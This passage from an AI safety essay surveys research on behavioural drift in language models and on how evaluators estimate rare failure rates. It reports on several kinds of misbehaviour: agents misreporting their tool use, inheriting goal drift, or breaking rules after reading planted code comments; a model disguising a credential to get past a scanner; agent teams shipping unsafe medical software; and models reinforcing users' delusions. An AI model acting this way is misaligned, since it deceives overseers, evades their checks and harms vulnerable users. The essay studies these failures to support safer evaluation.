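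One reader of the post argued that breaking a model's safety training should return it to something like its behaviour after original training, which would be incoherent more often than deliberately harmful. The same reader objected to using the word "drift" for a model that learns bad goals from rewards for completing tasks, because the rewards taught it those goals. Another reader thought that misalignment grows with a model's abilities rather than with the amount of fine-tuning. A third pointed out that even imperfect detectors are useful if a model has to become less capable to evade them.

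The distinction between drift and learning from a bad reward is probably the most useful of these for an evaluator. Unrelated changes tend to cancel out, but a flawed reward pushes the model in the same direction at every update. The number of updates therefore matters less than whether the rewards consistently favour a bad behaviour, as Composer's once did.

### Does the order of training matter?

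The lasting effect of earlier training depends on how much of it the model retains. Brennan and colleagues analyse an agent that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct, and that counts how often its surroundings have rewarded each. If it starts with a count of one for each, then after *T* rewards for the task and *C* for good conduct, the probability that it breaks the rule is

$$\frac{1+T}{2+T+C}$$

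After 98 rewards for good conduct, the agent breaks the rule 1% of the time. Ten rewards for the task alone raise this rate to 10%, and 98 raise it to 50%. After 998 rewards for good conduct, the agent starts at 0.1%. Ten rewards for the task alone then raise the rate to only 1.1%, and reaching 50% takes 998 in total. More early training proportionally increases the number of task rewards needed to reverse it completely, but violations become noticeably more common long before that.

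In this version of the model, only the totals matter, so giving the same rewards in a different order would leave the agent in the same final state. The order matters if the agent forgets older rewards. If it counted only its last 100 rewards, 50 rewards for the task would take it to 50%, however long the earlier training had lasted. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks and found that the result depends on both what a network learns to predict and how much experience it retains. They caution that language models may not work this way.

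Language models show some signs of both patterns. Ordinary fine-tuning can remove refusals within 25 steps, but it can also leave an earlier steering edit in the weights almost intact. On-policy training is another reason the order of training matters, because it can't reinforce behavior that an earlier stage has trained the model not to produce. The therapy experiments fit this explanation.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) directly tests how the order of training stages affects the values that language models express, by changing the order and keeping everything else the same. Every model starts with SFT. Some then go through GRPO followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and others go through these two stages in reverse. Other models stop after one or two stages, which helps separate the effect of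 the latest stage from what the model had already learned. The earlier stages use balanced data, so most models reach the last stage with no strong preference either way.

Evaluators could use the same design to check a conversion by fitting it on a model trained in one order and testing whether it predicts how a model trained in the other order responds to a further update. Matching test scores wouldn't be enough, since two models can give the same answers and still respond very differently to a single gradient step.

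## How far do long conversations and agentic tasks move a model?

A conversation can move a model well away from its usual behaviour within 15 turns, without any change to its weights, but the topic matters more than the length. Length alone is also a poor predictor of how far agents move from their goals. Most recent models kept to their goal through a few dozen steps, but did worse when they took over another agent's flawed work, read persuasive comments in the files they were editing, or shared a job with other agents. Conversation is the only one of these pressures that researchers have measured on the same scale as steering.

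### A direction for the default assistant

The helpful assistant is one of many characters a language model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how close the model is to that character. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts for each role, which gave 1,200 replies per role. An automated judge picked out the replies in which the model fully took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the words of those replies, at a middle layer. They did the same for replies the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

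$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its average activation onto *v*. High values mean the model is close to its default character.

The Assistant Axis seems to reflect a real feature of the models. The team also computed the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the default assistant, and its cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models. Characters such as the bard and the ghost were at one end of this direction, and the consultant and the reviewer were at the other. The default assistant lay within 3% of one end of the range, but on the next nine directions it was at least 27% from either end.

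Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to claim to be someone else. Qwen, told to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. In a separate test, prompts that asked for a harmful character got harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end reduced that rate substantially, while steering away raised it only slightly, perhaps because the prompts had already produced most of the effect.

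### Conversations and steering on one scale

Lu and colleagues scaled their steering to the average length of the activations at the chosen layer, measured on a public collection of chats. If *N* is that average length and *v* has length one, steering at strength α adds α*N* to the position of every activation. A conversation that lowers a model's average position from *p*₀ to *p* has therefore moved it as far along the axis as steering at strength

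$$\alpha = \frac{p - p_0}{N}$$

For example, if the average length were 50 and a conversation lowered the position by 5, the drift would equal a steering strength of −0.1.

There is no published figure for a typical drift in steering units. The study shows conversational positions and steering strengths in separate charts and doesn't state the average lengths needed to convert between them. The researchers' code is public, and an evaluator could get the figure by rerunning the conversations and recording *N*.

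Even then, the figure would equate only distances along one direction. The main directions along which the roles differed account for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chats. A conversation about grief also moves activations in many other directions, while steering moves them only along the axis. In Nghiem and colleagues' fine-tuning results, models that moved equally far along trait directions misbehaved at very different rates, so equal distances may not mean similar behavior.

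A calibration test could check whether a model behaves the same way when steering and conversation move it equally far. The tester would steer a model during coding conversations until it reached the position that therapy conversations produce, then ask the same harmful questions of the steered model and of one in a real therapy conversation. If the steered model gave more harmful replies, steering would be a cautious substitute for real therapy conversations, since it would overstate their effect.

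### Which conversations cause drift?

To measure natural drift, the team had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play human users in conversations covering coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. For each topic, they wrote five user characters and generated 20 subjects for each. Every pairing of a tested model with a model playing the user therefore produced 100 conversations per topic, each up to 15 turns long.

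The models mostly stayed near the default position in coding and writing conversations. Therapy and philosophy conversations moved all three models towards the other end, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most in philosophy, and Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because users asked it for distinctive creative voices.

These curves are averages over many conversations, but a margin depends on the most extreme ones. The tested models had no system prompt, unlike most commercial products, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Human reviewers checked that the conversations looked natural, but a simulated user follows instructions about what to discuss and might press a subject for longer than a person would. The load across a whole service also depends on how many users have such conversations.

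### Why the number of turns is a poor measure of dose

The researchers converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used regression to predict the model's position in its next reply. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

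The second result is consistent with the first, and is roughly what we should expect if each reply's position depends on the message before it. The change between two replies then depends on two messages, but the regression used only the later one. If successive messages were unrelated, the R² for the change would be half the R² for position, or about 0.27 to 0.39. Successive messages in a real conversation are usually similar, which lowers the R² for the change further.

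How far a model moves therefore depends on what the turns contain, not just on how many there are. Requests for editing, technical explanations and practical instructions kept models near the default. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away. Fifteen requests for help with code may leave a model where it started, while one demand that it describe its inner experience may move it a long way.

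Drift can also reverse as a conversation gets longer. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker who sold inside information, and its position dropped. Ordinary how-to questions later brought its position back to the normal range. The user then asked how to obtain a fake passport. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it refused this one in half of the reruns.

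This differs from Bigelow and colleagues' formula for in-context examples, which adds up the evidence from every example. But the regression doesn't prove that earlier turns are unimportant. A user in distress writes things at turn 12 that they wouldn't have written at turn 1, so the latest message reflects much of the conversation's history. Researchers could separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier turns by sending the same message after different histories and comparing the positions of the replies.

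For now, an evaluator would do better to record the position of every reply than to count turns. The share of replies below a chosen position, or the lowest position in each conversation, would be a more useful measure of the pressure on the model.

### Does drift make a model harmful?

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test how position relates to harm. In the first turn, the model was given one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The correlations between position in the first turn and the rate of harmful replies in the second were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

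A position far from the assistant did not reliably indicate harmful behavior. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so a position there is reassuring, while a distant position is mainly a reason to test further.

The experiment assigned roles to the model instead of letting it drift over a conversation. The role was still in the context when the model was asked the harmful question, so part of the correlation probably comes from what the role implied. Nobody has measured the same relationship after a long therapy conversation, which is the case evaluators would most want to know about.

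Stronger evidence that position affects behaviour comes from a method called activation capping. It leaves an activation alone if its position is above a floor τ and otherwise raises it to the floor:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

With a floor of 5, an activation at position 3 rises to 5, and an activation at position 7 doesn't change. The floor was set near the default assistant's average position and applied at eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. Harmful replies to prompts that imposed a harmful character fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

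The team chose the layers and the floor using the same kinds of tests it reported results on, so the benefit might be smaller on new kinds of tests. About 40% of the harmful replies remained, so those must depend on something other than a low position on this axis at those layers.

For long conversations, the evidence for capping is a few case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, and Llama's position gradually slid down until the model endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Given the same messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. A developer who used capping would directly limit this kind of drift in deployment. An evaluator would then have to repeat the elicitation tests with capping on, because capping would also change how the model responds to steering.

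### When models talk to each other

Conversations between models can settle into an attractor state, a pattern they return to from many starting points. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude Opus 4, in which two copies moved from philosophy to profuse gratitude and then to spiritual themes, emoji or silence. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* quotes Anthropic's finding that this happened without training intended to cause it. When the models could end the conversation, they usually stopped after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual stage. A test that forces 30 turns can therefore measure a state that models would rarely reach if they could stop.

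Other models' long conversations with themselves end up on different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several Claude models. It lists the most common topic as consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%) and performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%). In an Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 drafted successive versions of a "Growth Contract" and asked each other for details that neither could supply. Since the endpoint changes between versions of a model, a conversion fitted to one version's long conversations may not hold for the next.

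Attractor states may seem hard to reconcile with the finding that position follows the latest message. But when two models talk, each message is a response to the other's last reply, so drift can feed back into the conversation. Suppose each turn adds a push *c*, and a share ρ of the existing drift returns through the other party's next message. After *t* turns the drift is

$$x_t = c\,\frac{1-\rho^{t}}{1-\rho}$$

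With *c* = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the drift is 7.9 after 15 turns and levels off at 10. With ρ = 0.2, it levels off at 1.25 after about three turns. Two copies of a model talking to each other might resemble the first case, and a programmer who brings a new bug each time might resemble the second. Because the drift levels off in both cases, all conversations beyond some length match the same dose of steering.

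In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested how models influence each other. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between copies of the same model and then between different models, and compared embeddings of the final replies. On a scale where 0 is a model's endpoint when debating itself and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku to 0.27. Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. On average, paired models ended 24% closer together than their endpoints from debating themselves.

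Some of this movement may be noise. The scale starts from a single self-play endpoint for each topic, and that endpoint varies between runs. A model that happened to end one run far from its usual region would tend to move back on the next, which can register as movement towards its partner. Repeating the self-play debates and scoring the second run as if it were a mixed debate would show how large this effect is.

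The paper's main score for whether models have distinct endpoints is also less informative than it appears. The paper divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and treats any value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two groups already includes the spread of both, so the score can't fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Of the eight models scored, four were below 2 and only Gemini Flash, at 4.1, was far above 2. Better evidence for distinct endpoints comes from repeated runs, which ended in similar regions, and from the models' distinctive conversational habits.

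Ko and Geiping measured the text of the replies rather than the activations, so their results can't be converted into steering strengths. For open models, projecting the same debates onto the Assistant Axis would allow that conversion. It would also help to know how stable the states are. *Mapping LLM attractor states* describes a small attempt to test this, on the theory that such patterns resist small disturbances but not large ones. Knowing the smallest push that moves a model out of a harmful state would be as useful to an evaluator as knowing the smallest push that moves it into one.

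### Goal drift in agents

Agents can also move away from the goal they were given, which is known as goal drift. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up through actions that each look plausible.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to protect the environment. Drift was essentially the share of the money that the agent invested against its stated goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at or very near zero for 30 steps.

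Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no drift on their own, but when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, they generally continued in the wrong direction for the next ten. Of the newer models that took over, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The others mostly went wrong immediately, although they had already handled a record of earlier steps at least as long without drifting. The quality of the earlier work therefore probably mattered more than its length.

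In a second experiment, the agent had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. Most models did drift more in the 32-step version, both on their own and after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. However, many of the models that took over invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. If the fund received the same amount at every step, then ten steps after the switch, an agent that never sold anything would still have 62% of its money in the wrong shares in the 16-step version and 76% in the 32-step version. Part of the effect attributed to context length could therefore come from the larger portfolio built up in the first phase.

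The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, so most people would have considered drift an improvement. Goal drift measures therefore capture disobedience, which isn't always unsafe.

How often a model followed its system prompt in a short test didn't predict whether it would drift. Menon and colleagues gave each agent a user message that directly contradicted the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

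Pressure can also come from the material an agent works on. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 tasks in a row, with one rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while the code contained comments in favor of the check. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its ten runs at the start, but in all ten by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run.

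Most of the drift in these experiments was towards security or privacy. Grok sometimes drifted the other way, exporting personal data without anonymising it after reading comments that favoured more useful data. An attacker able to edit the code could exploit either tendency, for instance by inventing a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions.

Each new task exposed the agent to more persuasive comments, so the dose-response pattern over 12 tasks may reflect the comments as well as the number of tasks. Without the comments, violations mostly stayed rare. They rose for GPT-5 mini and Grok in one experiment, though a second check found no sign that those violations were deliberate. Saebo and colleagues could separate the two effects by giving an agent eight tasks without comments and introducing the first comment at the ninth.

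### Working in a team

A team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent built on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the models were versions of Claude, and no agent had a hostile role.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety goal and the cost limit.

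Teams of agents chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The other models' gaps on that task were between 12 and 17 points. A model's result on one team task is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal either gap.

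The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. A programmer assigned one part might never run the whole system, or might notice that it missed sick patients but decide that fixing it was not its job. To test this explanation, they recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 18 points after accounting for testing, 17 after adding discovery and 4 after adding attempted fixes. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

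That figure may be too high, because another model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's final result. Its instructions required quotations as evidence and prohibited reasoning backwards from the outcome, but the result could still have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped to explain the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The remedies give some independent support. Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviews focused on safety. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, usually helped. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It returned the sepsis results to the single-agent range and nearly closed the gap on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

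Srinivasan and colleagues used only one team size for these two tasks, so their results don't show how safety changes with the number of agents. It is also unclear what to compare such a trend with, because each programmer could be behaving exactly as it was trained to, by staying within its assignment, while the team produced an unsafe program.

### Pressures that elicitation tests leave out

Some pressures in agentic tasks resemble those that testers already apply. A transcript inherited from a weaker agent works much like a prompt full of bad examples, and persuasive comments in code are a form of prompt attack. An evaluator could measure both as doses by varying the number of flawed steps in the transcript or the number of comments.

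Fine-tuning, steering and in-context examples don't reproduce divided responsibility, because they all act on one model and don't change who is responsible for the result. Tests with fixed prompts also leave out the feedback between agents that produces attractor states, because the prompts don't change as the model drifts.

The effects of an agent's own earlier actions are also missing. An agent that has bought the wrong shares has to reverse those purchases to return to its goal, even if its activations are back to normal. Blocked tasks create another kind of pressure. OpenAI's long-running model disguised an access credential only after a scanner had stopped it from using the credential openly. A test in which every tool works would never create that situation.

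Evaluators could turn these conditions into graded tests by varying how many agents share a job, how many past actions need correcting or how many times a tool refuses a request. For team size, they could find the steering strength at which a single agent's sepsis program became as unsafe as the team's, and check whether that strength also predicted the team's result on the news task. The results for Mythos Preview suggest that it might not, in which case evaluators would have to test teams directly.

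## How do unusual users change the load?

A few users can put far more pressure on a model than the rest, and an average over typical traffic may barely reflect them. Developers now have several ways to estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use, but these work best for common kinds of conversation and for users who resemble past users.

Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, a rate of 10⁻⁵. In this invented example, one group of users accounts for 0.5% of conversations and writes in a way that raises the log-odds of failure by 4. That multiplies the odds by *e*⁴, or about 55, so the group's failure rate is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. The overall rate is then

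$$0.995 \times 10^{-5} + 0.005 \times (5.5 \times 10^{-4}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

The group's failure rate is 55 times the ordinary rate, but the group raises the overall rate by only about a quarter. Detecting that rise in typical traffic would take a very large sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that measuring a rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ takes about 10 million samples. By contrast, 10,000 conversations from the group alone would contain five or six failures on average, compared with 0.1 at the ordinary rate.

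The strength of the shift matters more than the size of the group. Doubling the group doubles its failures, but raising the shift from 4 to 8 in log-odds multiplies them by more than 50. The group then accounts for about 94% of all failures. The shift also reduces the group's safety margin. If a safety case allows a failure rate of 1%, ordinary conversations are 6.9 below that limit in log-odds, while the group's conversations, with a shift of 4, are only 2.9 below it. A fine-tune that added 3 to everyone's log-odds would leave ordinary users well within the limit but put the group over it.

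### How common are such users?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis or unusual attachment.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

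ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive cited in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). The first row would then cover about 560,000 people a week, and each of the other rows about 1.2 million. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 90% of those messages but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In every 10,000 messages, it would flag about one real case and ten false ones.

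Anthropic has comparable data for Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest for severity. The researchers worked from totals and summaries of many similar conversations, without reading individual ones. About 1 conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. In 0.076%, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. The screening missed slightly more than 10% of relevant conversations, so the true rates are probably a little higher.

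The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The gap between these two ordinary uses is more than 2 in log-odds, half the shift in the invented example. The risk also rose with the user's vulnerability and dependence on Claude. These figures aren't pure failure rates for the model, because the ratings depend partly on what the user does, such as handing over every moral decision, and they count the potential for harm whether or not harm followed.

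Neither OpenAI's figures nor the main results from Sharma and colleagues give separate rates for speakers of minority languages or people in unusual occupations. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If people in these groups phrase requests unusually, they might get quite different failure rates, though the experiment compared wordings rather than groups of people.

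### Replaying real conversations

Developers can measure a load before release by replaying old conversations with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades it. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model. After release, the team checks the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

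The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
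| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, those in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right.

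Overall, however, replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour no better than assuming they would match the previous model's. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So it helps most when rates have changed substantially, which an evaluator can't know in advance.

Replay's forecast errors on emotional reliance and mental health matter most here, because model failures in these areas probably affect the users counted in OpenAI's prevalence figures. Replay predicted that both failure rates would fall slightly, but both rose. An evaluator who had used the emotional-reliance forecast as the load would have set it at a third of its actual value, an error of about 1.1 in log-odds.

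To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because users' messages were the same, any difference from the model's real record had to come from the replay set-up. Most of the largest errors came from the set-up, which generated replies through different software from the live product. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that users' conversations don't change much between releases a few months apart.

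Outside researchers can't see private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Agents are harder to replay because their tools change files and contact other systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using the original code and records of past tool calls. A model asked to tell real sessions from imitations was wrong about half the time, no better than guessing.

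Even a very large replay can miss a small group. The GPT-5.4 check used about 700,000 real replies, and the team assumed that its audit would detect any new problem that appeared at least ten times. That limits the check to problems more common than about 1 in 35,000. In the invented example, a sample of that size would contain about nine failures with the unusual group and seven without it.

A developer who can identify the group can replay its conversations separately and weight the result by the group's share of traffic. Finding groups that nobody has thought of is harder. OpenAI has tried searching past conversations for ones where the user's mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its published rules for model behaviour.

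### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 samples from a model typically contain no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, that result rules out only failure rates above about 0.15%, which is far higher than any rate in the invented example.

Asking a model the same question many times makes it more likely to give at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

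To avoid drawing 10,000 samples each time, they steered the model towards harmful answers and then corrected for the steering. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of reply *x* under the steered model, *p*(*x*) its probability under the original, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then *k* steered replies give the estimate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

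For example, if 20% of the steered replies are harmful and steering made each of them 2,000 times more likely, the original model's rate of harmful replies is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repeated sampling and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

With this method, the evaluator doesn't need to convert steering strength into an equivalent load, because the formula removes the steering's effect exactly. But the method gives the failure rate only for the prompts the evaluator supplies, and it can't show which prompts unusual users will write.

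Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce the event and reweighting its outputs in the same way. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2, an old and very small model, on average 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Each estimate used 128 samples after the copy was trained. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion weights.

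Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with variation between prompts. They estimate each test prompt's own probability of producing the bad behaviour, take the ten highest and extrapolate to prompts worse than any in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The theory of extreme values suggests that for large *n*

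$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where *C* and β are constants fitted to the ten prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails once in a million tries and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The exponent of ten has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then fail about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

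Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on machine-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings they tested, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

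The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and the researchers didn't study what happens when the users change. Even when the users stay the same, a sample can miss a small group. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis, as OpenAI estimates, a random sample of 900 messages has a 91% chance of containing none. The fitted curve would then describe only the other messages, while a deployment of 90,000 messages would include about nine from the group. If the model responds to those nine differently, the evaluator couldn't tell from the sample. Sampling known groups separately would avoid this.

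### When the model changes but its name doesn't

Kirgis and colleagues studied how ChatGPT responds to users who are drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations, each opening with one of 14 messages, such as a claim that the lifts in the user's building were responding to their thoughts. Graders scored every ChatGPT reply for four harmful behaviours, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including pushing back and suggesting professional help.

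The team tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August run on the same 14 openings. Both runs used the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one. By October, the balance had reversed. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test probably doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain, because the comparison relied on GPT-5 as the grader, and human graders put the October ratio at about 2.6 to 1 in favour of helpful behaviour.

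This could happen because, according to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. The company also updated GPT-5 that autumn to handle users in distress better. OpenAI reports that on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% with the August version to 92% with the new one. That is a change of about 3.4 in log-odds, nearly as large as the difference between ordinary users and the group in the invented example. The update's timing fits the reversal, though Kirgis and colleagues don't establish its cause. Bad replies fell more on the test (89%) than in real traffic (65%, by OpenAI's estimate).

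This change was an improvement, but the next could make things worse. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured how often successive GPT models produced replies linked to delusions. The rate rose from 32% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and had fallen to 16% by GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's time in service than it changed between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what users wrote could both contribute to this variation, so reports of a measured load should give the date as well as the model name.

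Evaluators also need to record which product they tested. OpenAI describes the API version as the one ChatGPT uses, yet in the October tests GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.4 in the ChatGPT interface. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was small and in the other direction. An outside evaluator who tests only through the API could therefore set the load too high for one model and slightly too low for another. The samples were small, with 14 conversations for each combination, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

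### New users and recognisable tests

Replay and forecasting both assume that future users will resemble past ones. A new tool or ability can attract people with different needs, whose conversations aren't in earlier records. OpenAI's replay also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everyone who had declined to let the company train on their data. People discussing something painful might well prefer temporary chats, so the sample may contain too few of them.

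The model can also change who uses it and how. Kirgis and colleagues describe users attached to GPT-4o who complained that GPT-5 couldn't follow the private language they had developed with the older model. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Training on such ratings could encourage the kind of exploitation that Eshuijs and colleagues saw with simulated users.

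Such conversations became more common in Claude's user-feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after Anthropic released new models in May 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or only the mix of people who send feedback did. Replaying conversations could help separate these causes. Running old conversations through the new model shows the effect of the model, and running new conversations through the old model shows the effect of the users.

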